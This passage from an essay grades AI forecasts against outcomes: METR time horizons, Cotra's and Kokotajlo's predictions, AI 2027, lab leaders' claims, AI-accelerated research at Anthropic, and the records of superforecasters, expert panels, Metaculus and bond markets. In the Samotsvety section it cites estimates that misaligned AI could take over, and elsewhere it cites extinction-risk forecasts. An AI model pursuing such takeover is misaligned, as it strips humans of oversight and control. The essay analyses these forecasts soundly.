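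This is what someone starting from one hour in March 2025 would have projected with each doubling time:

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | mid-2029 |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | mid-2027 |

The reported 27 hours is nearly four times what the old trend implied. The faster trend would have given too high a figure, partly because the speed-up was gradual. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Forecasters could see the trend speeding up, but they couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd writes that he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends, and that those forecasts were too low.

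Measurement errors affect forecast dates less than the choice of doubling time does. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that errors in estimating how long people take on the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a date by only about four months, whereas the two doubling times in the table put the working-month milestone two years apart.

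Cotra, who now works at METR, has made some of the most careful forecasts of this kind. She came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the old trend, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a model reached roughly 12 hours, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast, but METR had moved to harder tasks, so the figure doesn't show which forecast was better.

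That January she had also named ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She checked them in August in Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models. AI had done two of the easier five, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the mathematical olympiad, and could probably do a third, making a simple story game. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it had not yet made a coherent four-minute film. Among the harder five, AI was far from being able to organise a wedding, and only mathematics publishable in a top journal looked achieved. Cotra counted that as true in spirit because AI still explained its proofs badly.

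Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had forecast, but her probabilities look more accurate than that suggests. A calibrated forecaster with her probabilities would expect four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to succeed by December. With four and a half months left, about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones had succeeded. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten tasks and she chose and graded them herself, but it suggests that she knows how uncertain to be about the coming year.

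### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Kokotajlo, whose review of forecasting tournaments appeared in 2019, published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT. Some of its main claims can now be graded:

| Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, amid intense hype | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and ChatGPT set off a boom | Right |
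| 2024: companies refine their models and don't train much bigger ones | OpenAI released a clearly bigger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 | Mostly right |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Too late |
| By 2026: AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories | No split on that scale | Wrong |
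| 2026: the age of the AI assistant begins | AI assistants are in everyday use | Right, if anything late |

Few people described the period so well in advance. But Kokotajlo, like Brooks, gave no probabilities for these events. People also remember his story because it matched what happened, and they have forgotten many stories from the same year that did not.

Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the developments that the scenario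 places at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029, and at 75% around the end of 2028.

The individual results behind the averages varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, when the authors had expected 85%. The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall result depends on how they combine them. Averaging every prediction individually gives 75% rather than 65%, though the authors think that is a worse measure.

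They had also mistakenly published a curve for coding time horizons at an 80% success rate that did not come from their model. By February, progress was at 66% of the pace expected from that curve, but 104% of the pace in a central run of the model. Readers had only the published curve to judge by. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, one reader pointed out that the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's new GPT-5 managed 25 minutes.

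A pseudonymous critic had more serious objections to the model. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes the critic's complaint that the AI 2027 authors presented a short story as the product of "rigorous modelling and data analysis". One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it began at a second or an hour. This assumption largely determines the date before any data are considered. Doubling times did shorten between 2025 and 2026, which supports the general idea but doesn't show that they will keep shortening at any particular rate.

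Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their biggest change in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was a METR report which, by their calculation, implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

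New evidence should move a forecast, so the change is not a fault in itself. To test whether someone's forecasts move too much, one can add up the squares of the changes in the probability they give a fixed event. If they are updating correctly, the total will on average be no more than p(1 − p), where p is their first probability. Someone who starts at 20%, falls to 10% and jumps to 60% has a total of 0.26, while the limit on the average is 0.16. A single run can exceed the limit by chance, so the test needs many forecasts. It can't be applied to the AI Futures Project's best-known dates because they are for different milestones.

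Still, in February the authors thought AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario, and nine months later they thought it was five months ahead. They had learned something about how fast AI was progressing at one company. But a single report on something outsiders can barely measure moved their forecast by more than a year, and another could move it back.

### What laboratory leaders know

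The heads of AI companies can see systems that nobody outside has used, but they also need to raise money. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* and Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) collect some of their dated claims:

| Speaker | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), May 2024 | AGI "next year" | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
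| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), early 2025 | AGI probably before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger also counts the claim about code as a miss. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and the claim's accuracy is very different for Anthropic's programmers than for programmers worldwide.

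Todd found that most other forecasters had underestimated progress over the past 18 months, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. A reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This rule is useful for near-term claims, but Todd worked it out after the events, and over longer periods it allows for large errors. In January 2025 the end of 2027 was three years away. Tripling that would let Amodei's forecast come true as late as the end of 2033.

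In August 2026, Anthropic understated how much AI was speeding up its research, though we would expect it to exaggerate if the leaders only wanted to impress investors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI had accelerated its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Twofold acceleration is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company also had a reason to stay below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold in July.

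METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

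Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply about the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guessed that AI was making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12 times.

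The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to justify a smaller claim.

Even so, people inside the companies seem to have been more accurate about 2026 than most outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. He argues that insiders had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and that outsiders should have believed them.

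Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it.

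## How superforecasters, expert panels and markets have done

Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms publish probabilities, so anyone can score them once the outcomes are known. Their records bear on whether general forecasting skill or knowledge of AI helps more, and on whether people who are right about the next few years are more likely to be right about 2050 or 2100. People disagree about both.

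### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered forecasters on the platform Hypermind $5,000 in prizes per question to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores. On MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests, the best AI at the time scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%, which was higher than the forecasters had expected before 2025.

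They also expected 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and the result was 68%. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks. Recognising actions in videos improved somewhat faster than they expected, and recognising images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly.

The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have looked too high. Nobody could have predicted the day, but the forecasters' real mistake was giving almost no probability to a jump of that size. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which excuses some of them but not Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit, and the group gave only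 about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50%.

Steinhardt suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse. He had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too optimistic, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

He changed his mind after the next round. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, followed by the AI experts in a separate tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The ranking is rough, because he was grading himself and because the separate tournament had asked about 2024, so he used Metaculus's latest forecast in place of an outcome. But his explanation for the experts' improvement is plausible. He had formed his low opinion of them from hallway conversations, whereas in the tournament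 they wrote down numbers and had a small reward for being right. If he is right, the quick answers that researchers gave in AI Impacts' surveys may understate how well they could forecast with more effort.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The separate tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (Hadshar (2023) reverses the two numbers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*) According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. In the fourth stage, participants read another team's arguments and could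 revise their forecasts again.

The organisers paid people for persuading others, but few changed their minds, and after four months of argument the two groups were nearly as far apart as when they started. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

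There are also more mundane explanations. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants recall waiting more than a week for replies and struggling through hastily written notes. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also atypical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger.

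By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a simple extension of the current trend, or even an assumption that nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

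On AI, the two groups were not equal. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| AI benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the outcomes two to four times as much probability in every row. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

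It is also unclear whether the experts did better because they knew more about AI. Experts in the tournament expected fast progress in other technologies too. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. People who are optimistic about the technology they study will forecast better than sceptics when it advances quickly, as AI happened to, and worse when it doesn't.

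### From short-term accuracy to 2100

The institute had hoped to use participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about the next two or three years to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between that accuracy and their views of any long-term risk, including the risk of AI causing extinction.

This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has pointed out that the two camps often gave similar answers to the short-term questions. If worried and unworried people expect the same thing in 2024, we can't learn from the outcome which of them is right about 2100.

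The superforecasters' long-term answers were also not fully consistent. In the tournament, they gave even odds that "advanced AI" would arrive by 2060, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Both answers could be right, because the survey used a stricter definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as much. But they also gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and only a 3% chance of such a year by 2100. The second number should be at least as high as the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The difference is small, but it suggests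 that even practised forecasters had not worked out a consistent view.

More questions resolve in 2030, including ones on American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, and software's share of the American economy. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom says yes, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' 99% and the experts' 91% will be too close to show which group forecast better.

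### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from experts in industry, universities and policy research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

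The institute misreported an early result from the panel. Panellists read descriptions of AI in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what share of the panel would pick each as the closest match when the time came. The average expert predicted that 23% would pick rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. A predicted share can differ widely from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Readers complained, and in December 2025 the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

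In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the probability of AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

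People often quote these forecasts without the condition that AGI arrives this century, which makes them sound more confident than they are. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. By the experts' figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The gap between superforecasters' and experts' dates for advanced AI seems to have mostly closed since 2022. Superforecasters then expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, and now they expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. The surveys used different definitions, so we can't compare their dates directly. But superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's importance by about twice as much as experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

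Todd, who is himself on the panel, compared some of its forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
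| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

The panel's forecast of time horizons was out of date almost as soon as the panel made it. METR published the 3.1-hour result three days before the survey closed. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. On time horizons, though, the superforecasters were slightly closer than the experts.

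Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. A forecaster can predict that AI will reach benchmarks years later than it does and still be right about when the economy will change, if companies are slow to use AI's capabilities.

In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

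How badly the forecasters did depends on whether the institute applies the two-year waiting rule that Mayland found. If it does, the question will resolve as "no" for 2027, and his 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If the forecasts are scored on whether AI solved the problem, his 2% gets 0.96 and the experts' 10% gets 0.81. Mayland's forecast was a good answer to the question as written, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability.

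### Metaculus and the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. Metaculus's forecast for when someone would settle the problem had been in the 2040s in July and was about 2035 just before the announcement.

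Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns against reading the 2035 date as what forecasters believed that week. Many users don't update their forecasts after entering them, so the platform's date lags behind their views. He thinks they really expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026. The lag is a fair excuse for the users, but people who consult the platform to find out what is likely still see an outdated forecast.

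Claude did no better at this forecast. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days, its answer was 0.05%. The announcement also affected betting on P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem. In real-money betting, the odds that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low and the new odds were an overreaction.

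Metaculus did well in Steinhardt's 2023 comparison, so its AGI dates deserve some attention. In October 2022 its users expected weakly general AI in 2028 and general AI in 2040. By mid-2026 the date for weakly general AI had hardly changed, but the date for general AI had moved about a decade earlier, to November 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that, over a longer period, forecasts on such questions have gone from 50 years away to five.

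If a forecast keeps moving in the same direction, the forecasters may be reacting too slowly to new evidence. A run of real surprises would produce the same pattern, and there have been some. Either way, someone who relied on Metaculus's 2022 forecast of when general AI would arrive would have planned around a date that its users no longer expect.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety published much shorter timelines than the tournament's superforecasters. In January 2023 its members gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a very capable person with access to experts. A few months earlier they had given a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, if no other catastrophe came first.

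Readers who worried about AI took these numbers as evidence against the superforecasters' lower estimates. One commenter on the tournament's results pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done especially well in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 forecasting contest, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This may mean that the very best forecasters are more worried. The commenter admitted that this was only a handful of cases, and that forecasters in the same community may share its views for reasons other than skill. Samotsvety's MATH forecast is another reason for caution, because its members underestimated AI on the one paid test of their knowledge described here. If that error is typical, though, their AGI dates are too late.

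### What interest rates say about the date

Investors in long-term bonds lose money if they are wrong about the next 30 years. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that these investors do not expect transformative AI soon. The argument starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

real rate = impatience + growth ÷ willingness to shift consumption over time

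People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. Expecting transformative AI should therefore raise real interest rates, whether people think it will go well or cause extinction. Since real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or the markets are badly wrong.

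Suppose impatience is 1% and the willingness to shift consumption is 1. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it is 31%. Now take a 30-year bond and an AI boom in which growth stays at 2% for 20 years and then runs at 30% for ten. What matters is how likely investors think the boom is:

| Chance of the AI boom | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
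| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of the boom barely changes the rate. People would be so rich after a boom that the bond's payout would hardly matter to them, so they value the bond almost entirely for the case where no boom comes. Real rates can move by 0.3 points for many ordinary reasons. In this example, low rates are good evidence that investors don't *confidently* expect transformative AI within 30 years, but they don't show whether investors think it impossible or give it a 10% chance.

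Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to treating growth as a single thing, since it can mean new and better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar will buy a cure in 2050 that no money can buy today, people may want to save more, which would push rates down. Others doubt that people who fear extinction would spend much more now, since it makes more sense to plan for the futures in which they survive. Investors might also see some chance of an AI boom and some chance of long stagnation, with opposite effects on rates that cancel out. Halperin has conceded that rates are consistent with this but thinks it unlikely.

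Chow and colleagues found in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that, across countries, real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer, the formula linking growth and rates suggests that long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth or become less worried about extreme outcomes, but the yields alone can't show which.
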